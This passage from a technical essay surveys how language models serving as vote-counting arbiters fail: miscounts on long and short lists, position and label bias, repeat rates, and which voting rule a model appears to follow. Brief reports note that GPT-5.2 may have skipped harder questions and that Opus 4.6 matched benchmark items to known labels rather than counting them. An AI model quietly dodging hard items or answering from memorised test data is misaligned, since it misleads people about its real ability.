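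The version of the benchmark most relevant to ballots includes the correct labels in the prompt, since a ballot is much like a text with its label attached. Adding the labels raised scores by only 0.8 to 10.9 points across four models, and the gain was not consistently larger on longer prompts. If misclassified texts were the main problem, scores should have risen sharply, especially on long prompts. Bertsch and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is finding the relevant items and adding them up. This suggests that a model may miscount even clearly written ballots.

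### Newer scores and memorised answers

Evidence about newer models is patchier. In *LCM*, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on one of the Oolong datasets, with prompts of up to a million tokens. Without tools, its score fell steeply beyond 65K tokens and was below 20 for the longest prompts. Their company was using this baseline to test its own product, but the decline is consistent with the earlier results.

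*TrajLong* (2026) reports 78.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning and 68.0 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, but it uses its own testing procedure, so these numbers don't belong in the table above. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (October 2026) says frontier models still haven't saturated the synthetic half, but it cites earlier results in which GPT-5 came first, so this is weak evidence about the newest models. A tester should run the counting tests on the actual arbiter rather than rely on a published score.

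Another drawback of published data is that a model may recognise it. Ehrlich and Blackman found that Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised the Oolong texts. In one case it matched all 3,182 questions in the prompt to a public dataset and took the count from the known labels. They excluded such cases where they could see the model's reasoning, but they had none to inspect for the version without tools. An arbiter could recognise a famous textbook election in the same way, so freshly generated profiles are safer.

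### More reasoning and missing answers

Asking the model to think for longer helped mainly on short prompts. Bertsch and colleagues compared high and low reasoning settings for GPT-5-nano and found little difference beyond 64K tokens. At 256K, the high setting did slightly worse. They guess that on a short prompt the model has room to label every item in turn, and that extra reasoning encourages it to do so. Among Gemini 3 Pro's answers to prompts of equal length, longer reasoning was associated with more errors, though harder questions may have caused both.

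Some models reached a token limit before they answered. DeepSeek-R1 gave no answer in 56.3% of 2,400 sampled attempts. At 256K tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its reasoning limit and returned nothing in 64% of cases, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in 45%.

GPT-5.2's poor scores, by contrast, reflect refusals as well as miscounts. At 256K tokens, it attempted only 32% of the questions and got 52.8% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% of those right. GPT-5.2 may have skipped the harder questions, so its higher accuracy on the ones it attempted doesn't prove that it counts better.

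For each profile size, a tester should record how often the arbiter answers, how often its answers are exactly right, and how far off its wrong counts are. An arbiter that replies that 2,000 ballots are too many to count has not made a counting error, and may only need a shorter list or a tool.

### Patterns in short lists

Counting can go wrong on short lists too. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download) how many items were in a bracketed list. Every model received the same 1,300 lists, with 20 at each length from 3 to 15 for each of five kinds of item: common English words, rare words, words from another language, words from several languages and random strings.

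| Model | Correct on common words | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 86% | Mostly too high, with a slight advantage on even lengths |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | A nearby even number for an odd length |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 58% | A nearby even number for an odd length |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 45% | A nearby even number for an odd length |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | Almost always too low |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | A nearby even number for an odd length |
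| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | A few mid-sized numbers, such as 8, 9 and 11 |

Accuracy could change sharply when a list grew by one item. Qwen 2.5 32B counted every list of 10 common words correctly but only 5% of the lists of 11, for which it tended to answer 12. All seven models did better on random strings than on common words, even though the strings took about four times as many tokens, so long or unusual items don't explain the errors.

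C beats A by 11 to 10 in Profile 1, the smallest possible majority of 21 voters, so misreading one ballot could change the result. A single error could also affect the plurality result. An arbiter that counted 8 first choices for C instead of 7 would report a tie with A, and the tie-break would then decide the winner.

Averaging many runs reduces errors that scatter around the right number, but it doesn't correct a consistent error. If an arbiter always answers 12 when the count is 11, the average of 100 runs is still 12. A low repeat rate doesn't rule out this kind of error either. Changing the true count by one is a more informative test. If the tester adds a ballot that ranks C first, the reported number of first choices for C should rise by exactly one. An arbiter that answers 8 both before and after the change has miscounted at least once.

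Ait Hou and colleagues fitted a simple formula, called a *linear probe*, to predict counts from the models' internal activity on lists of common words. When a model's answer was wrong, the probe still found the true count in 85–96% of cases, compared with about 7% when they fitted it to shuffled counts. This suggests that the error often arises late, as the model turns an internal count into a written number, but it doesn't prove that the model could use that count. The probe also failed to extend beyond the counts used to fit it. After fitting on lists of 3 to 10 items, it estimated about 10 items for lists of 11 to 15.

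These models were older, and the prompt made them answer at once by asking for only one integer. Three of them reached accuracy between 97% and 100% on lists of 10 to 15 items when told to list the items before counting. An arbiter that can write out its working may therefore avoid most of these errors, and a test that demands a one-word answer could be causing them. But R1-Distill, which is trained to reason first, still favoured even numbers under the original instruction.

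Qwen 2.5 32B almost always got even lengths right when the lists were in brackets, but it got only 13% of them right when the researchers put the lists in a paragraph about a warehouse inventory. Results from a tidy ballot list may therefore not carry over to preferences embedded in prose.

### Code and computed tallies

The most reliable way to avoid counting errors is to count with software. The arbiter can write and run a program, or the tester can compute the tallies and put them in the prompt.

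*Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compares several approaches using 174 record sequences from Oolong, turned into questions with two possible answers. For example, a model might have to choose between "Handle Immediately" and "Continue Monitoring" depending on whether more than 100 users had reported an error. The records were already labeled, so the test measured aggregation rather than the ability to read messy text.

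When the models read all the records, Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4 scored between 28% and 43%, depending on the prompt. With a computed statistic in the prompt, they scored 92.0% and 99.4%, respectively. Part of this gap arises because 80 of the 174 sequences exceeded the models' 150K-token limit and were counted as wrong. On the 94 that fitted, the best results without the statistic were 57.4% for Qwen and 79.8% for Gemma, compared with 96.8% and 100% with it. Qwen's 57.4% is poor, since random guessing would be right about half the time.

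The researchers also let both models write Python programs for 1,200 questions, and every answer was correct. Qwen averaged 1,260 tokens per question this way and Gemma 209, compared with about 2 for choosing an answer from a supplied statistic. The extra tokens hardly matter for a single decision about an empty lot, but they could add up over thousands of test runs.

Qwen got only 93.0% of 3,969 questions right even when the prompt contained the exact statistic, so some of its errors did not come from counting. The rule-from-tallies test would catch this kind of failure in an arbiter. When the prompt contained a deliberately false statistic, Qwen gave the answer that statistic implied 92.8% of the time and Gemma 100%. An arbiter will probably follow a wrong tally too, so the tester should check the tallying software by hand on a few profiles.

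If the prompt names a rule and the ballots have a fixed format, tallying with the tester's own software is simpler because the tester can write one program and use it for every profile. If the prompt names no rule, a program written by the arbiter can compute whatever the arbiter treats as important, and the tester can read the program to see what it counted. But the arbiter may write a different program each time, and some may be wrong.

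Code helps less when preferences have to be picked out of conversation. The other half of Oolong uses transcripts of people playing Dungeons & Dragons, a role-playing game, with questions about dice rolls and spells that fans had counted by hand. Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a search tool and the ability to run code for up to five steps. It scored 16 to 18 points lower than when it only read the transcripts. A discussion among simulated residents would pose the same kind of problem, because preferences must be extracted from the text before a program can count them.

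Tools also change the meaning of a benchmark score. *SWE-Pruner Pro* (2026) puts the Oolong texts in a file and lets the model search, sort and count lines with standard commands, usually in 3 to 14 steps. The scoring matches the original benchmark, but a high score may now reflect a well-chosen command. Anyone who compares arbiters by such scores should first check which ones had tools.

### Counting in batches

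The arbiter can also divide a long list into batches and count each one separately. Lumer, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, report results for GPT-5 on 199 Oolong questions:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Read the whole text | 59.2% |
| Split the text and call the model on each part, without tools | 64.4% |
| Write code to search and count | 71.8% |
| Write a script that hands entries to helper models with tools | 81.4% |

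With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of GPT-5, the last method scored 89.8%. The first three scores come from earlier work on the same questions, while the last is for a system that Lumer and colleagues built themselves. They attribute the lower score for plain code to its reliance on text patterns, which can't reliably classify a message or a film review. Ballots in a fixed format avoid this problem because "B > C > A" already states the ranking.

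With the best method, GPT-5 scored 69.3% on questions with numerical answers, compared with 86–89% on questions about labels, users and comparisons. The scores at each length are imprecise because they come from only 14 to 16 questions. At a million tokens, the score was 53.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 26.7% to 80.0%. A tester who uses 15 profiles per size will get similarly imprecise results.

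The safest approach is to have models read the items and software add up the answers. In the system that Ehrlich and Blackman tested, a model handles each item separately and returns its answer in a fixed form, and ordinary code then totals the answers. The system averaged 29 points more than Opus 4.6 without tools. For written comments, a model could likewise extract one ranking from each comment, and the tester could check a sample of the rankings against the original comments.

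Each batch must return tallies and not a winner. Suppose that the first batch contains the ten voters in Profile 1 with ABC or BAC ballots, and the second contains the other eleven:

| | First batch | Second batch | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda points for A | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Borda points for B | 12 | 15 | 27 |
| Borda points for C | 0 | 18 | 18 |

B wins overall by 9 points, but A wins the first batch and C wins the second, so an arbiter that combined only the batch winners would never consider B. Plurality, instant runoff and Copeland elect the same batch winners, so using any of these rules within the batches would still exclude B. In an instant runoff, the arbiter should add up the first choices from all the batches before it eliminates anyone, then return to the ballots for the next round.

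Song and colleagues call a summary *mergeable* if combining the summaries of separate segments gives the same result as summarising everything in one pass. They needed to count how many different users reported an error, which is harder than adding up ballots because a user who appears in two segments must be counted only once. Their system uses an existing method, HyperLogLog, which converts each user's identity into a slot number and a value, and keeps only the highest value in each slot. A repeated identity produces the same slot and value, so it changes nothing. To merge the summaries of two segments, the software takes the higher value in each slot.

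This worked for up to 256 segments and gave exactly the same readout as a single pass. The readout is an estimate, with an average error of 1.6% in a test on a million records. That is impressive for a two-kilobyte summary, but it would not be accurate enough for a close election. First-choice counts and pairwise tallies don't need an estimate, because each voter appears once and the software can add the batches together. If people might have voted twice, exact software should remove the duplicates first.

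### Knowledge of voting rules

An arbiter that counts perfectly may still fail because it doesn't know the rule, and knowing facts about a rule is different from being able to apply it. In *Social Choice Quiz Results*, Peters (2026) gave a range of models 25 questions about social choice in February. The scores ran from 5 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 20 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GPT-5.2 got 12. Almost all the questions were about the properties of rules, and none asked for the winner of a given profile. Several concerned the division of goods or of parliamentary seats, which an arbiter choosing one option doesn't need to understand. Peters gave all 25 questions in one prompt and notes that this tests stamina.

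One question that shows the difference asks how many times, in the worst case, someone running an instant runoff must ask a voter for their favourite among a set of options. After the first round, only supporters of the eliminated option need to name a new favourite. With n voters and k options remaining, the weakest option has at most n/k supporters, so starting from m options, the total over all rounds is on the order of n log m questions. Ten of the eleven sets of answers gave about nm, the number needed to ask everyone again in every round. A model that misses the shortcut can still find the right winner by asking everyone each time.

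By contrast, the three models in Du's test made no errors applying named rules to ten ratings. Peters's quiz used different models, so the two results can't show how closely knowledge and execution are related, but they do show why a tester shouldn't infer one from the other.

A tester can separate the two by running the rule-from-tallies test twice, once with only the name "instant runoff" in the prompt and once with every step spelled out, including the tie-break. An arbiter that succeeds only with the full instructions probably hadn't learned the rule or was using a different version of it, and the tester can fix this by keeping the instructions in the prompt. If it fails both times, a clearer description is unlikely to help, and software should determine the winner.

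## Testing the effect of order and labels

An arbiter that applies the rule and counts correctly should pick the same winner however the prompt orders the ballots or names the options. Voting theory calls these two requirements *anonymity* and *neutrality*. Let F(P) be the winner on profile P. Anonymity means that F(π(P)) = F(P) for every reordering π of the voters, which is why grouped ballots are sufficient. Neutrality means that renaming the options only renames the winner, so F(σ(P)) = σ(F(P)) for every renaming σ.

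When there are no ties, plurality, instant runoff, Borda and Copeland satisfy both properties, so an arbiter applying one of these rules has made an error if either kind of change alters its answer. If the prompt names no rule, a group can still expect both properties, unless it wants to give some voters more weight or wants the arbiter to consider facts about the options that aren't on the ballots.

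### Rewriting the prompt

A tester can make four changes to Profile 1, the neighbourhood vote on a car park (A), a garden (B) and a playground (C):

| Change | What the tester does | Correct instant-runoff answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the ballots | Lists the 21 ballots in a new random order | C, the playground |
| Rotate the options | Introduces the playground first, then the car park and the garden, and keeps the letters | C, the playground |
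| Swap the letters | Calls the garden A, the playground B and the car park C, and rewrites the ballots to match | B, the playground |
| Swap the names | Exchanges the words "car park" and "playground" everywhere, and keeps the letters | C, now called the car park |

After either kind of swap, the tester has to translate the answer back before comparing it with the original. When the letters change, the eight ABC ballots become CAB, the two BAC ballots become ACB, the four BCA ballots become ABC and the seven CBA ballots become BAC. An arbiter that answers C to both prompts has changed its decision from the playground to the car park.

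Rotating the options and swapping their letters should be separate tests, because if option A always comes first, a bias towards the first position looks the same as a bias towards the letter A. Swapping the options' names tests whether the arbiter favours playgrounds over car parks regardless of what the residents want.

*Counterbalancing* means arranging a test so that every option appears equally often in every position. Three rotations (ABC, BCA and CAB) are enough for three options, but B then comes straight after A in two of the lists and never straight before it. Using all six possible orders avoids this imbalance.

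### Ties

Suppose two people vote, one ranking A above B and the other ranking B above A. Swapping the names of the options turns each ballot into the other, so the group still has one ballot of each kind. Under anonymity the winner must stay the same, because only the order of the voters has changed, but under neutrality the winner must switch. Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2025) note in *Learning How to Vote with Principles* that no rule that always elects a single winner can be both anonymous and neutral. Majority rule does satisfy both when an odd number of people choose between two options.

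When the ballots are tied, an arbiter that must name one option has to use something else to choose, and it could easily use the order of the list. If it picks whichever tied option comes first, its answer will change when the tester rotates the list, even if it ignores the order when there is a clear winner.

The tester can use software to find the profiles that are tied under each rule in the study and analyse them separately. If the prompt names a rule, the tie-break should refer to the options by name, such as "in a tie, the car park comes before the garden, and the garden before the playground". A tester who swaps the names has to swap them in the tie-break too.

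Without a named rule, the tester can't exclude every tie, since two options may tie under a standard the arbiter uses that no rule on the tester's list captures. An arbiter that favors options by their listed order only on close profiles may be using that order to break ties. If it follows the order on an agreement profile, bias is a much better explanation.

### The repeat rate and excess change

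A changed answer means little without the repeat rate, which is how often a model's answer changes when the same prompt is run again. This rate differed widely between the models that Du tested. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, doesn't always bring it to zero. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested models that judge other models' answers, and some verdicts changed between identical runs even with a fixed model version and a temperature of zero.

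A tester should therefore subtract the repeat rate from the change rate after reordering. The difference is the *excess change*. These figures are invented:

| Comparison | Answers that differ | Excess change |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt run again | 10% | |
| Ballots shuffled | 13% | 3 points |
| Options rotated | 22% | 12 points |

Most of the change after shuffling the ballots would have happened without shuffling. If each row came from 400 independent pairs of answers, the margin of error would be about 4 points for shuffling and 5 for rotation. The 3-point difference for shuffling could then be chance, but the 12-point difference for rotation almost certainly reflects the order of the options.

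How often the model changes its decision when asked the same thing again has to be measured on the same profiles as the reordering test. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini changed about 14% of their verdicts on average when asked again. But on many of the 29 questions they never changed their verdict, and on one reasoning question GPT-4.1 mini's rate was 56%. With a baseline from easy profiles, reordering hard ones would look harmful even if it had no effect.

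It is also best to measure the repeat rate in both orders and average the two. Suppose the original prompt produces A half the time and B half the time, while the reordered prompt produces A 90% of the time. Two runs of the original prompt differ 50% of the time, and so do one run of the original and one of the reordered prompt. With only the original prompt as the baseline, the excess change would be zero, despite the large shift towards A. Two runs of the reordered prompt differ only 18% of the time, so the average baseline is 34% and the excess change is 16 points.

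With this averaged baseline, the expected excess change on a profile is half the sum of the squared differences between each option's shares in the two orders. It is zero only if the shares are the same in both orders. Squaring shrinks small differences, so if A's share falls from 90% to 80% and B gains the difference, the excess change is only 1 percentage point. The tester should therefore report the shares as well.

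### Random choices and stable biases

A high repeat rate isn't necessarily a fault. Suppose an arbiter chooses at random, picking A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Two runs agree if both produce A (0.81) or both produce B (0.01), so they differ 18% of the time. In general, this rate is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* argues that methods for aligning models with people's preferences should produce a probability for each option instead of a single winner. One simple method of this kind is to draw a ballot at random and elect its first choice. On Profile 1, this would elect A, B and C with probabilities 8/21, 6/21 and 7/21, and two draws would produce different winners 66% of the time. The method is still anonymous and neutral, because the order of the voters and the names of the options don't affect those probabilities.

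A model's choices can also vary because it switches between several consistent standards. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that no single ranking could explain models' own choices between pairs of options, and that a mixture of several rankings often predicted new choices better. An arbiter might similarly use Borda on most runs and instant runoff on the others, although that study didn't involve group decisions.

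*Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that a model judge can have a severe position bias even if it scores above 0.95 for agreement with itself, where 1 is perfect.

Comparing how often a judge repeats its verdicts in each order won't reliably reveal such a bias, because a judge could be equally stable in both orders while choosing different answers in each. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, one judge changed 2.86% of its verdicts on repeated runs with the answers in one order and 2.89% with them in the other. Better evidence about the effect of position is that the same model won the overall comparison in all ten runs, whichever position its answers had. But one of the two models was clearly stronger, and *Pinned and Still Unstable* cautions that position might still matter when answers are close in quality.

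### Position bias when options are close

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investments described by expected return and risk. The models had to answer with a single letter and no prior reasoning. Each choice appeared twice, with the investments exchanging places. For seven models with public weights, the researchers counted how often the model picked the same position both times:

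| Type of choice | Same position both times |
|---|---|
| One investment has a higher return and lower risk | 0% |
| One has a higher return but also higher risk | 14% |
| The two are equally good by the model's estimated preferences | 42% |

The researchers read these models' internal scores directly, so random variation between runs can't explain the results. They say position bias has no economic consequence because it appears only when the investments are identical. That is hard to reconcile with the 14% figure, which comes from investments that differ in both return and risk.

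These were not votes, but the pattern suggests which profiles to use. A tester who rotates the options only on profiles with an overwhelming winner may find no effect and wrongly conclude that order doesn't matter. A conflict profile such as Profile 1, where a reasonable case can be made for each option, is a more sensitive test.

When Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to give an explanation before answering, the estimated position effect grew in all four and reversed direction in one. Models trained to reason at length may behave differently.

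A tester can't assume that the first position has the advantage. In 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most model judges favoured it, and so did six of the seven models in the table above. But *BayesJudge* (2026), which had models compare summaries in both orders, found the opposite. Among the comparisons that showed a bias, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position both times in 794 of 908 and GPT-4o mini in 273 of 329. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was more balanced, with 68 for the second position and 38 for the first out of 142. (The order of a project list also affected the simulated voters in the Zurich budget experiment.)

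Published figures often mix position bias with random variation between runs. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent verdicts in 25.3% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a small Qwen model and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. If position doesn't affect a judge that can choose either answer or a tie, two of its verdicts on the same pair will differ at most 67% of the time on average. Position must therefore explain part of Llama's result, but random variation could in principle explain all of the inconsistency in the other two.

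### Adding an unwanted option

Buchanan and Foster also tested *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that a choice between two options shouldn't depend on a third. They added an investment that was worse than the original two and checked whether the odds between those two changed. Their index, which is 1 if the odds stay the same, ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. On a single choice, 0.122 would mean the odds had changed by a factor of about 15, and 0.920 would mean a factor of about 1.2. Even a large change in the odds can leave the same option as the favourite, and the researchers report that the models' order of preference was fairly stable.

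Many voting rules break this principle, so an arbiter that breaks it has not necessarily made an error. For example, removing the garden from Profile 1 changes the plurality winner from the car park to the playground. An arbiter that changes its answer in the same way has applied plurality correctly.

A fairer test adds a fourth option, D, that all 21 residents rank last. D gets no first choices and loses every head-to-head contest, and each of the other three options gains 21 points under Borda, so the winner stays the same under plurality, instant runoff, Borda and Copeland. If the arbiter's answers change more often than they do when the same prompt is repeated, either the extra option or the longer ballots affected them.

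### Separating position bias from other errors

*Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison* (Li, 2025) estimates how often a model prefers the worse of two texts, without knowing which is better. If the model errs with probability ε regardless of position and compares two texts once in each order, its verdicts will conflict with probability 2ε(1 − ε).

Suppose the model errs with probability ε₁ when the better text comes first and ε₂ when it comes second. The two orders then give conflicting verdicts with probability ε₁(1 − ε₂) + ε₂(1 − ε₁). Swapping ε₁ and ε₂ doesn't change this, so one comparison in each order can't show which is larger. Li therefore repeats each comparison up to three times per order. He ranks the texts by wins minus losses and looks for the error rates that best reproduce how far those scores differ from those of a perfectly consistent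 ranking.

Using 100 short poems, Li estimated that ChatGPT had an error rate of 13.0% if the rate is assumed to be uniform across both orders. When he estimated the orders separately, the rate was 15.5% with the better poem first and 10.0% with it second, but he says the difference isn't significant. Three changes to the prompt each shifted the uniform estimates by 35–39% on average.

The estimates are best treated as rough, because they also fit the data poorly. An error rate of 13% implies conflicting verdicts on about 23% of pairs, and the separate rates imply about 22%, but ChatGPT's verdicts conflicted on 39%. One possible reason is that ChatGPT errs more often on poems of similar quality, whereas the method assumes the same error rate for every pair.

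The method also assumes that one text is better, but on a conflict profile with no named rule, no option is objectively better. When the prompt does name a rule, the tester can use a simpler method, which is to compute the correct winner with software and compare the arbiter's accuracy when that option is listed first, in the middle and last. If accuracy is equally low in all three positions, something other than the option's position is causing the errors.

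### Accurate networks that fail the tests

High accuracy doesn't guarantee anonymity or neutrality. Hornischer and Terzopoulou trained small neural networks, not language models, to imitate plurality, Borda and Copeland in elections with up to 77 voters and seven options. One network trained on plurality was only 4.6 percentage points less accurate than the rule itself, but its neutrality score was 19.5 points lower. It was anonymous by design because it averaged over the ballots. Two other types of network often violated anonymity as well.

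Part of the gap arises because neutrality is the stricter test. Accuracy is scored on one answer per profile, but a profile counts as a neutrality violation if even one of 50 renamings produces an inconsistent answer. If the network had erred independently on 4.6% of the renamed profiles, about 90% of profiles would have had at least one failure. The actual rate was 19.5%, which suggests that the errors were concentrated on a minority of profiles. A violation rate is hard to interpret without the number of reorderings tested per profile.

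### What averaging repairs and conceals

Averaging over orders can restore neutrality. Hornischer and Terzopoulou took networks trained directly on principles such as anonymity, ran each one on every renaming of the options, translated the outputs back to the original names and averaged them. The share of profiles satisfying neutrality rose from between 67% and 76% to 100% for all three types of network. For two of the types, they also tried averaging over a sample of 12 option orders and 10 voter orders, which raised the share to only about 87%.

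An arbiter choosing among three options needs six runs to cover every order of the options, and the group can take the most common answer. Averaging over the order of the ballots is much harder, since the 21 ballots in Profile 1 have about 5 billion distinct orders. A program can avoid this problem by always writing the grouped ballots in the same sequence, so that the prompt is identical however the ballots arrive. That sequence may still favour an option. Alphabetical order, for example, always puts the ABC voters at the top, so the tester should also swap the letters assigned to the options.

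Averaging can also hide a serious fault. An arbiter that ignores the ballots and always picks the first option will choose A, B and C twice each over the six orders. An even-handed arbiter facing a difficult choice might produce the same totals. The tester can tell the two apart by recording the chosen option's position with each answer.

Reordering also leaves the set of options unchanged, so it can't remove any effect that the set has. *Judged in Company* (2026) compared models' decisions about the same items judged singly and in batches. It proves that voting over different orders of a batch can't remove the effect of which items are in it. Voting over 15 different batches helped only a little, with the majority differing from the single-item decision for 12.6% of items, compared with 16.0% for one batch. Similarly, running all six orders of the car park, garden and playground can't show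 whether the garden's presence affected the choice between the other two.

Averaging two mirrored prompts cancels a position effect only if the effect is equally strong in both. Buchanan and Foster found that the effect varied with the difficulty of the choice and the investments on offer. Qwen 3 8B favoured the first position on one set of choices and the second position on another.

A group that will run the arbiter only once does not benefit from averaging, so the relevant figures for it are the excess change between single runs and how often each option wins in the order the real prompt will use.

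## Inferring which rule the arbiter follows

An arbiter whose prompt names no rule may still behave as if it followed one. A tester can look for that rule by comparing the arbiter's choices with the winners under several rules. Profile 1, the neighbourhood vote on a car park (A), a garden (B) and a playground (C), is a poor test for this. The rules do elect different options (plurality elects A, instant runoff elects C, and Borda and Copeland elect B), but a single misread ballot can change the winner under one rule to the winner under another.

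### Miscounts that imitate another rule

If an arbiter running an instant runoff on Profile 1 misreads one BCA ballot as BAC, A wins the final round and the arbiter appears to follow plurality. If it instead misreads one CBA ballot as BCA, the first choices become 8 for A, 7 for B and 6 for C. C (the playground) then drops out in the first round instead of B (the garden). B beats A by 13 to 8, and the arbiter appears to follow Borda or Copeland.

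An arbiter that only counts first choices can also be mistaken for one that uses instant-runoff. If it misreads one ABC ballot as CBA, it counts 8 first choices for C and 7 for A, and picks C, the instant-runoff winner.

If the arbiter answers C on 98 of 100 runs when told to use instant runoff, miscounting probably doesn't explain why it answers A 40 times when the prompt names no rule.

### Profiles with wide margins

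Misreading a ballot for one option as a ballot for another changes the gap between them by two votes. If the gap is m votes, the arbiter must misread at least m/2 ballots to produce a tie, and more than that to reverse the result. Multiplying every count in Profile 1 by ten therefore raises the number of misread ballots needed for a tie to five.

That takes 210 ballots, and a longer list gives the arbiter more chances to make a mistake. A better-chosen profile needs fewer. Suppose there are three options, and each of these margins is at least m votes: the plurality winner's first-choice lead over the instant-runoff winner, the instant-runoff winner's first-choice lead over the third option, and the instant-runoff winner's lead in the final round. The third option then needs at least 2m first choices, because its ballots must make up the instant-runoff winner's deficit of at least m and still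 give it a final lead of at least m. The instant-runoff winner therefore has at least 3m first choices and the plurality winner at least 4m, so the smallest of the three margins can't exceed a ninth of the voters.

Profile 4 reaches that limit with 90 voters: 40 ABC, 20 BCA and 30 CBA. It has the same winners as Profile 1.

| Rule | Winner | Closest contests in Profile 1 | Closest contests in Profile 4 |
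|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | 8 to 7 | 40 to 30 |
| Instant runoff | C | 7 to 6, then 11 to 10 | 30 to 20, then 50 to 40 |
| Borda | B | 27 to 18 points | 110 to 80 points |
| Copeland | B | 13 to 8 | 50 to 40 |

The protection depends on the arbiter reading ballots one at a time. With grouped ballots, Profile 4 takes only three lines, but misreading "20 voters: B > C > A" as "B > A > C" changes all 20 ballots, and A wins the runoff 60 to 30.

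Comparing a narrow profile with a wide one also helps distinguish miscounting from a preference for first choices. If the arbiter answers A on 20% of runs with Profile 1 but hardly ever with Profile 4, miscounting is the more likely explanation, because the plurality winner is the same in both. If the share stays near 20%, that suggests a preference for first choices. The comparison isn't perfect, since an arbiter with no fixed rule might reasonably give more weight to a lead of ten than to a lead of one.

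### Free choices by three recent models

Du avoids most of these counting problems by using very small profiles. Two people rate five options, and the two rules are to choose the option with the highest total rating or the one with the highest minimum rating. The tests cover 2,000 profiles, half with random whole-number ratings from 0 to 10 and half with ratings from MovieLens, a website where people rate films from 0.5 to 5 stars.

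In each half, the two rules choose different options on 600 profiles. On another 200, both people have the same favourite and both rules choose it. On the remaining 200, the two people have different favourites but both rules choose the same option.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus each received every profile under three conditions, which makes 18,000 answers:

- **Unspecified:** the user asks for a joint recommendation and doesn't mention how to combine the ratings.
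- **Retained:** the user says that the model should not decide how to trade the two people's preferences off, and should ask if reasonable methods lead to different choices.
- **Delegated:** the user lets the model choose a reasonable method and asks for a brief explanation.

On the profiles where the rules conflict, the models recommended a single option in 93% to 98% of unspecified cases and in every delegated case. When the user retained the decision, the models recommended a single option in only one of 3,600 cases. They almost always explained which method led to which option and asked the user to choose. On profiles with a shared favourite, the models still usually recommended one option when the user retained the decision. GPT did so in 100% of these cases, Claude in 98.5% and Qwen in 82.8%.

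The models differed when the two people had different favourites but the rules agreed. With the decision retained, GPT recommended an option in 1.0% of these cases, Qwen in 20.3% and Claude in 65.3%. GPT's low rate is defensible, since a third rule might have chosen something else.

When the models did choose, their choices differed widely:

| Model | Ratings | Unspecified: highest total | Unspecified: highest minimum | Delegated: highest total | Delegated: highest minimum |
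|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Random | 95.5% | 4.5% | 79.2% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Films | 55.6% | 44.4% | 58.3% | 41.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Random | 43.9% | 54.2% | 52.8% | 44.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Films | 26.9% | 73.1% | 40.5% | 59.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Random | 59.2% | 40.8% | 81.0% | 18.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Films | 60.9% | 39.1% | 86.0% | 14.0% |

Inability to apply the rules can't explain this, since all three models made no errors when the prompt named one.

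Delegation didn't shift all the models in the same direction either. Among profiles where a model chose one of the two winners under both conditions, Qwen's share of choices for the highest total rose by 22 to 25 percentage points and Claude's by 8 to 13. GPT's share fell by 14 points with random ratings and barely changed with films. The request for an explanation, which only the delegated prompt included, may have caused part of these shifts.

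### Stable choices without a simple rule

Du's test of repeated and reworded prompts also included Qwen and a version about travel. The table shows how often each model's choice changed on 250 conflict profiles:

| Model | Identical prompt | Restaurants | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.0% | 15.2% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.4% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 10.0% | 17.6% | 14.4% |

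With 250 profiles, a difference of less than about 6 points from the first column could easily be due to chance. So both new versions probably affected GPT, and the restaurant version probably affected Qwen.

If Claude had picked a method at random on every run, in the proportions it showed with random ratings, two runs would have differed about 51% of the time. For Qwen, the figure would have been about 48%. The actual rates, in the first column, were 20.4% and 10.0%. So if the 250 profiles resembled the others, both models mostly kept to the same option on a given profile, favouring the total on some profiles and the minimum on others. GPT's 8.0% is close to the 9% that random switching would produce.

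A blend of the two standards could explain the stable choices. Suppose an arbiter scores each option by adding 0.6 times its lower rating to its total. In Du's example of a conflict, option C has ratings of 1 and 9, and D has two 4s. C scores 10.6 and D scores 10.4, so the arbiter chooses C, which has the higher total. If one film has ratings of 2 and 5 and another has 3 and 3.5, the first scores 8.2 and the second 8.3, so the arbiter chooses the second, which has the higher minimum. The arbiter used the same rule both times, but a table of shares would make it look as if it had switched between two.

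The labels can also fit more than one rule. Multiplying the two ratings gives 16 for D and 9 for C, so an arbiter that maximised the product would choose D and be labelled as choosing the highest minimum. Du describes choices as consistent with a rule, without claiming that the model used it.

The study covers single requests with explicit ratings, so it provides little evidence about larger groups, written preferences or negotiation. Its film ratings come from people who weren't choosing together. A model update could change the shares. The coding of the answers is a smaller concern, because an automated judge sorted them without information about which model wrote them. Human checks of 270 answers agreed with its coding at least 98.5% of the time.

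### A mixture model

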